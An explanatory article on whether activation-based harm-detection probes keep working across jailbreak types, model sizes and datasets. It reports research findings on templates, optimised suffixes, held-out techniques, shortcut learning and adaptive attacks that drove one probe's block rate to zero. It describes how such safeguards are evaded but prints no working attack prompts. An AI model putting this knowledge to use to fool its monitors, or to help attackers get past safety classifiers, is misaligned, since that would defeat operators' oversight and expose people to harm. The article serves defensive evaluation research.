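# How Harm-Detection Probes Hold Up Across Jailbreak Techniques and Model Sizes

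## What is a harm-detection probe, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A harm-detection probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to classify a request, or the model's answer to it, as harmful or not. Developers run these probes alongside chatbots and coding agents to catch people who want help with cyberattacks, weapons or other serious harm. Before probes were used this way, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached simple classifiers to the layers of neural networks to study the role each layer plays.

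Developers want probes mainly because they cost little to run. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that this adds about 25% to running costs when one Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screens the traffic of a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe adds almost nothing because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has to compute anyway. Google uses probes on its Gemini models, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which presents the research behind that deployment, reports that probes can fail when inputs differ from the training data, for instance by being much longer.

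### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. That vector is the activation. Most probes take it from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for one token as

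activation after layer l = activation after layer l−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from the current token and earlier ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the result for each token separately. Since information flows only forwards through the text, the last token is the only one in the prompt whose activation can reflect the whole prompt.

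Anyone building a probe therefore has to pick a layer and a token position. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token at the last layer, while Kramár and colleagues used every token at a layer near the middle. A probe that reads many tokens also needs a rule for combining them into one prediction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared three rules: using the last token alone, averaging the scores of all tokens, and learning how much weight to give each token. The best rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

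The simplest probe is linear. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text.

Researchers commonly find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. Each harmful example adds a penalty of −log p and each harmless one adds −log(1 − p), so a wrong prediction with p near 0 or 1 adds a much larger penalty than one with p near 0.5. The difference of class means needs no such optimisation, because w is just the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones. *Investigating Linear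 Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the cut-off at the midpoint between the scores of the two average activations.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful training prompts average (3, 1, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1, 0). The harmful average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the harmless average scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. Setting b = −2.5 puts the threshold at zero. A new harmful request with activation (2, 1, 5) scores 4 − 1 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe flags it. The third entry, 5, has no effect because its weight is zero.

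Next, the user puts the same request inside a role-play story, and the activation shifts to (1.5, 2, 5). The score drops to 3 − 2 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the request gets through even though it is just as harmful as before. Only experiments can show which real jailbreaks, if any, push activations across the boundary like this.

The two training methods can place that boundary differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression uses every training activation and can find a direction that separates the classes better. But Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a drawback of logistic regression for probes that tell true statements from false ones. If an unrelated property also varies in the training data, logistic regression may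 get a cleaner split by tilting w away from the direction that carries the concept. Neither method is always better. On one Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio found logistic regression better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but not sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and sparse probes

A probe that reads the whole activation vector is a dense probe. The trouble with dense vectors is that a single entry seldom has a single meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to pull them apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to train one on a language model. In its common form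 an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector f. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few entries that remain, and ĥ is its attempt. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures the reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in f, penalises using many or large entries. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger λ gives sparser vectors and worse reconstructions.

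Each entry of f is a feature with its own direction, given by a column of W_dec. The activation (2, 1, 5) from the example above might be decomposed as 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1), with two features active and all the others at zero. Real SAEs have far more features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SAEs for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which about 80 or 160 are active on an average token. They penalised the number of active features rather than the sum of their sizes, and gave each feature its own learned cut-off.

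Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept and that a classifier built on concepts will also work on unfamiliar text, but the training loss guarantees neither. The training uses no labels for harm, and He and colleagues drew their text from educational web pages, which are unlikely to contain many jailbreaks.

A sparse probe takes SAE features as input instead of the raw activation, often only the k most useful ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compute each feature's average over the positive training examples and over the negative ones. They keep the k features whose averages differ most, with k at 16 or 128 in their main experiments, and fit a logistic regression to those alone. The sparse probe is still a linear classifier of SAE features, but it can't use information the SAE fails to capture, which a dense probe could still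 use.

Each SAE is also specific to one location in one model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs trained on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Feature 500 in one of these SAEs has no built-in relation to feature 500 in another.

### How to grade a probe

One common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold and is convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales.

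An operator has to choose a threshold, though, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of harmful examples a probe catches when its threshold is set to flag only a fixed share of harmless ones, such as 1%. Even at 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a probe that scores 5% of harmless prompts above every harmful prompt, and the other 95% below them all, has an AUROC of 0.95. But its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero, because any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags that 5%. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that the low rates count for more.

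A probe's recall, the share of harmful text it catches, depends on the threshold at which it flags text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Both thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The same threshold may flag far more than 5% of a different collection of harmless text, so the false-positive rate needs to be checked again whenever the data change.

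### What a jailbreak is, and three labels that get mixed up

A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request meant to make the model comply with it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, sort jailbreaks into wrappers, which leave the request intact inside a template, and re-writers, which rephrase it. A finer list is more useful for testing probes:

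- Role-play templates tell the model to answer as a character without rules.
- Added suffixes are strings, often gibberish found by automated search, that the attacker appends to the request.
- Rewrites put the request in other words, for example as an appeal to expert authority.
- Encodings hide the request in a cipher or in program code.
- Multi-turn attacks approach the goal over several messages, each of which may look innocent.
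- Translation into another language exploits safety training that is often stronger in English.

Papers on jailbreaks label examples "harmful" or "jailbreak" for different reasons. The request may be harmful, the text may be a jailbreak attempt, or the jailbreak may have succeeded. For example, "Tell me how to build a bomb" is a harmful request on its own. It becomes part of a jailbreak attempt when someone adds text meant to get around the model's refusal, and the jailbreak succeeds only if the model then gives the instructions.

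| What happens | Harmful request? | Jailbreak attempt? | Jailbreak succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks directly and the model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| The user asks directly and the model explains | Yes | No | No |
| The user adds a role-play story and the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user adds the story and the model plays along but writes nonsense | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user adds the story and the model gives working instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

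A request for a bread recipe is harmless even when the same story surrounds it. A dataset that labels prompts by their template would still count it as a jailbreak, and a probe trained on that dataset would detect role-play.

Real datasets mix these labels. In the test set used by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, about 4,000 of the harmful examples are dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, included whether or not the disguise worked. Another 2,500 are inputs from human attackers that did produce a harmful answer. Their training data also counts attempts to teach the model a new cipher as forbidden content, so their probes are trained partly to classify a disguise technique as harmful.

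Jailbreak success is also easy to mismeasure. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the absence of phrases like "I cannot help you" does not reliably show that a jailbreak worked, so they switched to a classifier that judges the content of the answer. Alfano and colleagues labelled each passage of a conversation separately, because a harmful request may get a harmless reply.

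### Harmfulness is not refusal

Safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe could score well in ordinary tests by detecting the coming refusal rather than the harm. Such a probe would fail on jailbreaks that suppress the refusal, which is when the operator needs it. Several studies suggest that the signals for harm and refusal can be separated.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they tended to group by whether the model would refuse. Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore change whether it detects harmfulness or refusal.

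They also added a question after a harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the grouping alone because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, rather than just correlating with it.

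*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence by comparing 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and its instruction-trained version. Probes could already read harmfulness in the base models, and instruction training did not systematically improve this. The MLP modules' contribution to refusal, however, grew in all 18 pairs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer.

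The harm and refusal signals are distinct but connected. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed SAE features tied to harmful content, refusal features later in the network also weakened, by much more than when they suppressed random features. Even with a separate harm signal, jailbreaks may still evade a probe. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found some jailbreaks that lower the harm signal in the prompt and others that lower only refusal.

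### Robust to what?

A probe is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, but calling a probe robust is not very informative without specifying how the conditions differ.

A held-out attack is a jailbreak technique absent from the training data. For example, Assogba and colleagues trained their defence on five wrapper attacks, then tested it on a sixth with an unusual structure and on six re-writers. Their defence edits activations rather than classifying them, but the test design is the same. Holding out particular prompts while keeping their technique in the training data is a much weaker test.

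A probe can fail on a new dataset even without a jailbreak. The topics and phrasing differ, and the harmless examples may be harder to classify. A typical hard negative is "How to kill a Python process", a harmless question that looks harmful. Wang and colleagues report accuracy above 98% on unseen prompts from the datasets they trained on, but close to zero in some cases on new datasets of harmful requests.

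In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the prompt in response to the detector, which a fixed test set cannot reproduce. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that people had adapted to their company's model, and estimate that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But in a replay, the attackers cannot respond to the probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

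A probe's weights w are specific to one model, and they don't even fit another model whose activations have a different length. To test robustness to model size, researchers therefore train new probes with the same data and method on smaller and larger models from one family, then compare them. They test robustness to model family the same way, using models of similar size from, say, the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The two tests need to be separate because going from a small Gemma to a large Llama changes both size and family, so the comparison can't show which change caused the result.

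## Which jailbreaks hide harm from a probe?

Most jailbreaks that researchers have examined weaken a model's internal harm signal without removing it, so probes still catch many of them. Attacks that adapt to the probe are much harder to catch. In an August 2026 experiment, a probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an automated attacker had tailored to it.

Which jailbreaks hide harm also depends on whether the classifier learned to detect harmful requests, jailbreak attempts or jailbreak success. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence that the classifier does well on the other two.

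### Role-play and other templates

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) make the broadest comparison of jailbreak types in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They applied 26 types to 352 harmful questions and recorded the activations of seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Many of the types are templates. One, called AIM, gives the model a persona without safety rules, and another asks for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic. Four of the models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) are easy to jailbreak. The other three, all Llama models, are much harder.

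To measure the harm signal, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words. They then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless questions from the mean for the harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction, to get a harm direction. The more closely a prompt's activation aligns with this direction, the more harmful the prompt looks inside the model. They measured this alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

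In most of the models, questions with a successful jailbreak produced a weaker harm signal than the same questions without one. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But a bigger drop did not mean a more effective jailbreak. The "distractors" and "poems" techniques tended to lower the signal most, yet "poems" worked on only 33% of the questions put to Vicuna 13B, while another jailbreak, AIM, worked on 97%. The persona template "evil confidant" worked on 96% of the questions put to Qwen1.5 14B, with a comparatively small drop. This is mildly good news for probes, because some of the most effective templates leave much of the signal in place.

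Ball and colleagues report only average similarities to one direction, so we can't tell from their results how many of these prompts a working probe would miss. A prompt with a weaker signal could still score above the probe's threshold.

The researchers also tested whether different jailbreaks have something in common. For each technique, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when the technique is added to a question. They then subtracted one technique's vector from the model's activations while it answered prompts that had succeeded using other techniques. On Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to about 2% on average, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length cut it to 66%.

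Next, they removed the harm direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. On Vicuna 13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, so a lower harm signal is a large part of what these techniques share on that model. On MPT 7B, the success rate rose only from 5% to 7%, so what the techniques share there has little to do with this harm direction. The contrast fits Chua and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks lower the harm signal and others lower only refusal.

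Jailbreak templates also produce a detectable pattern of their own in a model's activations. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed each layer's activations into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier on them to tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters and got high F1 scores on every one. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags. The two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers.

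This is evidence about jailbreak detection but little evidence about harm detection. The separation also appeared in three of the eight models that are base models, with no safety training, and in a Llama model whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Since it appears so early and without safety training, the classifier may be detecting the wording of the templates, in which case it would also flag a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, inside a role-play story.

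Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifier to decide which layers the stripped Llama model should skip on each prompt. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as stopped, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a proper answer. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona or role-play prompts. The test jailbreaks were new prompts from the same public collection as the training ones, so the experiment didn't hold out any techniques. It also included no attacks found by automated search.

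### Suffixes and automated rewrites

Automated attacks search for a prompt that works rather than relying on a person to write one. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a suffix to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts over many generations, and PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model rewrite the request. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied what remains of the harm signal when such attacks succeed. It also included many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

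The samples include only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attacked prompts produced 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. These samples are small, but every attack in them worked, so the harm signal that survives the jailbreaks can't come from failed attacks.

Yin and colleagues studied attention heads, many of which run in parallel in each layer, each adding its own output to the residual stream. They scored every head by how far its output pushed towards a direction that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. They then compared the scores for plain harmful requests with those for the successful attacks.

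Of the 416 heads examined in Llama-3-8B, 80 responded to harm and kept similar scores under the jailbreak attacks, 21 weakened and 17 strengthened. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, with 43 stable heads, 20 weakened and 19 strengthened out of 480. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

The averages in these results agree with the drop that Ball and colleagues found, and in both studies the signal was weaker but still present. In Llama-2-7B, the mean signal strength in the middle layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful attacks, or about 56% as strong. In Llama-3-8B, the signal for successful attacks was about 72% as strong as for plain harmful requests.

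The surviving share calls for some caution because Yin and colleagues averaged absolute values, which counts a head that pushes strongly in the wrong direction as signal. They also call the direction a refusal direction, but they computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, so it may contain some of both harm and refusal, which are distinct but connected.

A better test is whether the remaining signal is enough to detect attacks. Yin and colleagues built a detector that selects the components whose activity differs most between harmful and benign prompts and combines the strongest responses. It needs no training beyond this selection. The table gives its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes, on three collections of adversarial prompts.

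| Model | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | HarmBench (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.976 | 0.886 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.941 | 0.837 | 0.931 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.966 | 0.854 | 0.925 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.649 | 0.880 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.985 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.986 | 0.884 | 0.929 |

Most of these scores are high, and the detector often does far better than checking whether the model refuses. On SALAD-Bench, refusals alone give Gemma 2B a score of 0.270. Llama-2-7B is the exception, and it shows that a signal can survive an attack and still be hard to turn into a good detector. The researchers had traced the surviving signal to particular heads in this model and one other, yet its detector scores only 0.649 on SALAD-Bench. On the adversarial part of HarmBench, the detector scores 0.797, while the model's refusals alone score 0.832.

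Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, report even stronger results with a classifier that reads the last token's activation and can draw a curved boundary between classes, which a linear probe can't. They tested it on Llama-2-7B against nine attack techniques, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, role-play and a cipher. With the classifier in place, eight of the nine never succeeded and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time.

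The data that Mia and colleagues describe for their activation analysis contain all nine jailbreak techniques, so those figures appear to show that the classifier recognises new requests that use techniques it has already seen. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

Some of the nine attacks also had little effect on the model even without a defence. On another set of requests, GCG succeeded against an undefended Llama-2-7B only 0.19% of the time, and an attack that puts harmful examples in the prompt never succeeded. A success rate of zero with the classifier in place is therefore little evidence that the classifier stops those two attacks, but it is much stronger evidence that it stops AutoDAN, which succeeded 99% of the time without a defence.

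Mia and colleagues also observed that optimised jailbreaks generally lay further from benign prompts in their plots than plain harmful requests did. This is compatible with a weaker harm signal, because a jailbreak can change an activation a great deal while lowering the part of it that a harm probe measures.

The three-entry example from the first section shows how a jailbreak can make a prompt harder to recognise as harmful while making it much easier to recognise as unusual. The probe has weights (2, −1, 0) and constant −2.5, and the harmless prompts average (1, 2, 1). Suppose a plain harmful request has activation (3, 1, 1). Its score is 6 − 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, and it lies about 2.2 units from the harmless average. If a jailbreak changes the activation to (2, 1, 9), the score falls to 4 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the distance from the harmless average grows to about 8.1.

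### Techniques missing from the training data

A classifier that recognises a jailbreak by its form may fail on a form it has never seen. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this, although its probes predicted jailbreak success, not harm. The researchers gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 300 harmful requests, each unmodified and with each of 35 jailbreak techniques applied, for 10,800 prompts in all. An automatic grader decided whether each answer was harmful.

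Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe with two that can learn more complicated boundaries, a small neural network and a small transformer. The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, before the model began its response. The researchers first trained and tested the probes on the same mixture of techniques, with equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks. Then, for each of the most successful techniques, they trained the probes without it and tested them on it. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three kinds of probe. The last column gives averages over the held-out techniques.

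| Model | Known techniques | Held-out techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Accuracy fell on every model, and on Qwen2.5 7B it fell to about chance or below. The more flexible probes did not consistently solve the problem. Ministral did best, but the comparison is uneven because jailbreaks worked on it far more often, which gave more successful examples to balance against failures. Its test split had 1,138 prompts, compared with 197 to 498 for the other models, and its training split was proportionally larger.

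An uneven mix of successful and failed jailbreaks probably explains part of why some accuracies fall below 50%. The held-out tests appear to include all 300 requests for a technique, without balancing successes and failures. If a technique works on 10% of requests and the probe predicts success every time, the probe's accuracy is 10%, even if it scores the successful prompts higher than the failed ones. AUROC would distinguish a bad ranking from a badly placed threshold.

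These numbers measure how accurately probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, not how accurately they detect harm in new attacks. Every request in the dataset is harmful, so a perfect harm probe would give the same answer to all of them and score 50% on a test balanced between successful and failed jailbreaks. Success depends on how the model responds to a harmful request, which varies widely between models. AIM worked on more than 90% of requests to Ministral, while no technique worked on more than about 14% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B.

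The label for success is also noisier than the label for harm. Success depends on the particular reply and how the grader scores it, whereas a request is harmful or not regardless of the reply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured both sources of noise. When a grader received the same response twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. Two different graders agreed on 78% to 87% of responses in most comparisons on one model. Even with the randomness in text generation switched off, 6.3% of answers changed when identical prompts were rerun.

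The signals that the probes found do affect the models' behaviour, even though they carry over poorly to other jailbreak techniques. When Kirch and colleagues used the small neural network to push activations away from predicted jailbreak success, the models complied with 4.8% of plain harmful requests on average, down from 21.0%.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features, while Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks share a mechanism. The two experiments test different things. Subtracting a jailbreak vector, as Ball and colleagues did, may restore refusal regardless of why each prompt succeeded. Kirch and colleagues predicted which prompts would succeed, and a shift common to all jailbreaks doesn't help with that.

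There is hardly any evidence on whether encodings and ciphers hide harm from a probe. Ball and colleagues left out the encodings Base64 and ROT13. Kirch and colleagues included both, but these encodings were among the least successful techniques, so there were few working examples to learn from. Mia and colleagues report that a cipher attack worked 86% of the time on an undefended Llama-2-7B and never with their classifier in place. But the classifier's data contained the same attack, so it could have learned to flag any ciphered text. Running it on harmless requests in the same cipher would test whether it had.

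Ball and colleagues' study also does not show whether translation or multi-turn attacks hide harm from a probe. They tried translating prompts into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and they excluded attacks that run over several messages. Many-shot prompts contain invented dialogues but arrive as a single message, so results on them don't show how a probe handles a real multi-turn conversation.

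### Adaptive attacks

The attacks described so far were fixed. Some came from an automated search, but that search targeted only the language model, and the researchers ran the detector on the results afterwards. An adaptive attack targets the detector as well. A probe can do well against many fixed attacks and still fail completely against an adaptive one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards this way, separately and in combination, on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. One was a linear probe that read a middle layer. On Vicuna, the probe had an AUROC of 0.933 on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. They set its threshold to flag about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests but also 26 of the 100 harmless ones.

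They then attacked each of the 100 requests in three independent runs, using a search that took the probe into account. The probe blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts. Their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. With the probe in place, 73% of the attacks produced a harmful answer, compared with 74% without any safeguard.

The same probe design gave very different results depending on the prompts and the model:

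| Harmful prompts | Blocked on Vicuna-7B | Blocked on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 89% | 94% |
| Requests with one fixed suffix | 22% | 93% |
| Adaptive attack | 0% | About half |

The AUROC of 0.933 correctly described how the probe ranked the plain prompts, but it couldn't predict the result of the attack because the attacker replaced those prompts with others.

The probe also made almost no difference against a second adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies. This attack's success rate on Vicuna was 21% with the probe in place and 22% with no safeguard. It succeeded less often than the first attack because it tried fewer candidates, a median of 24 per request compared with 720.

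Adaptive attacks are also a problem for safeguards other than probes, and a safeguard that stops nearly all of one attack's attempts can be much weaker against another. The strongest of the seven safeguards was a separate 8-billion-parameter language model that read the prompts and answers. On Vicuna, the first attack succeeded against it in 3% of attempts. The second succeeded in 19%, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

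These experiments cover only single messages, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and simple linear probes. The attacker also knew exactly which defence was in place, whereas someone attacking a commercial service would usually know less. Still, the results show why replayed attacks, like those that Alfano and colleagues used, are weak evidence of how well a probe holds up against determined attackers.

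### Why a block rate is not a measure of protection

The middle-layer probe seemed to do much better on Llama-2-7B, where it blocked 514 of 800 prompts (64%), than on Vicuna, where it blocked only 30 of 800. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the Llama-2-7B prompts from the final results of eight searches, each covering 100 requests. Seven of the searches each targeted a single safeguard, and the eighth targeted the undefended model.

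Yet blocking those 514 prompts changed little, because Llama-2-7B refuses readily and most of them would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which prompts succeeded with and without the probe and found a correlation of 0.965, where 1 would mean the probe made no difference.

Another safeguard, a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens without using the model's internals, blocked fewer prompts but gave more protection. It blocked only 295 of the 800 prompts, but many of those would have worked, so its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520.

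A detector with a higher block rate can still prevent fewer successful attacks. Suppose that 15 of 100 attack prompts would succeed against an undefended model. If one detector blocks 64 prompts, all of them among the 85 that would have failed, the success rate is still 15%. If a second detector blocks only 10 prompts, but all 10 would have succeeded, the rate falls to 5%.

A probe's protection is the attack's success rate without the probe minus its success rate with the probe, measured on the same prompts. In the separate adaptive runs on Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded on 15% of requests with no safeguard and 30% with the probe. The runs against the probe started from the prompts that the undefended runs had produced and then searched further, so the higher rate doesn't show that the probe made attacks easier. When Alotaibi and Ahmed scored the same 800 prompts on Vicuna, the success rate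 was 73.5% without the probe and 71.1% with it.

The same distinction explains the adaptive result on Llama-2-7B, where the probe blocked about half of the prompts. In one run, the search found prompts that passed the probe for 52 of the 100 requests but none for the other 48. Without any safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48, so the probe added little protection for them.

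## Why do probes with near-perfect scores fail on new datasets?

Probes are usually near-perfect on prompts from the same datasets as their training data, but the same probe may miss most of the harmful prompts in a new dataset. It may have learned cues that separate harmful from harmless prompts only in the training datasets, or the scores it assigns may have shifted so that the old threshold no longer fits. An operator can correct for a shift by moving the threshold, but no threshold helps if harmful and harmless prompts get the same scores.

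### From 99% accuracy to 7.5%

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on narrow data. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, using at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to separate two classes by the widest margin.

Each probe was tested first on new prompts from its training datasets, then on three new datasets: Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. The table gives the accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B.

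| Harmful training data | Familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it equals recall, and the second probe missed 92.5% of the prompts. Across the study's seven models, recall on HarmBench ranged from zero to about 31%.

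Probing a different layer didn't help much. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench examples. In a related test on one Gemma model, replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network also made little difference.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and for nearly all the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones was somewhere in the models' computation, but the probes didn't detect it.

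### What the probes responded to

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a request harmful. If most harmful training prompts begin with "How to" and few harmless ones do, those two words are a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues tested how well wording alone could identify harmful text by training naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Without using a language model, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on data similar to their training data, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate most harmful and harmless examples in these datasets, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording. This doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

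Wang and colleagues then tested the probes' cues more directly by having GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts, replacing the dangerous content with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the datasets.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost the original phrasing. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The results for AdvBench prompts on Llama-3.1-8B fit in a two-by-two table, which also shows what is missing:

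| Share of prompts flagged | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all | Not tested |
| Harmless | 79% | 4% |

The bottom row is good evidence that wording has a large effect on this probe. Filling in the empty cell, by testing the probe on paraphrased harmful prompts, would show whether it detects anything else. If it still flagged nearly all of those prompts, it would be responding to harm as well as wording, but if it flagged only about 4%, wording alone would explain its results.

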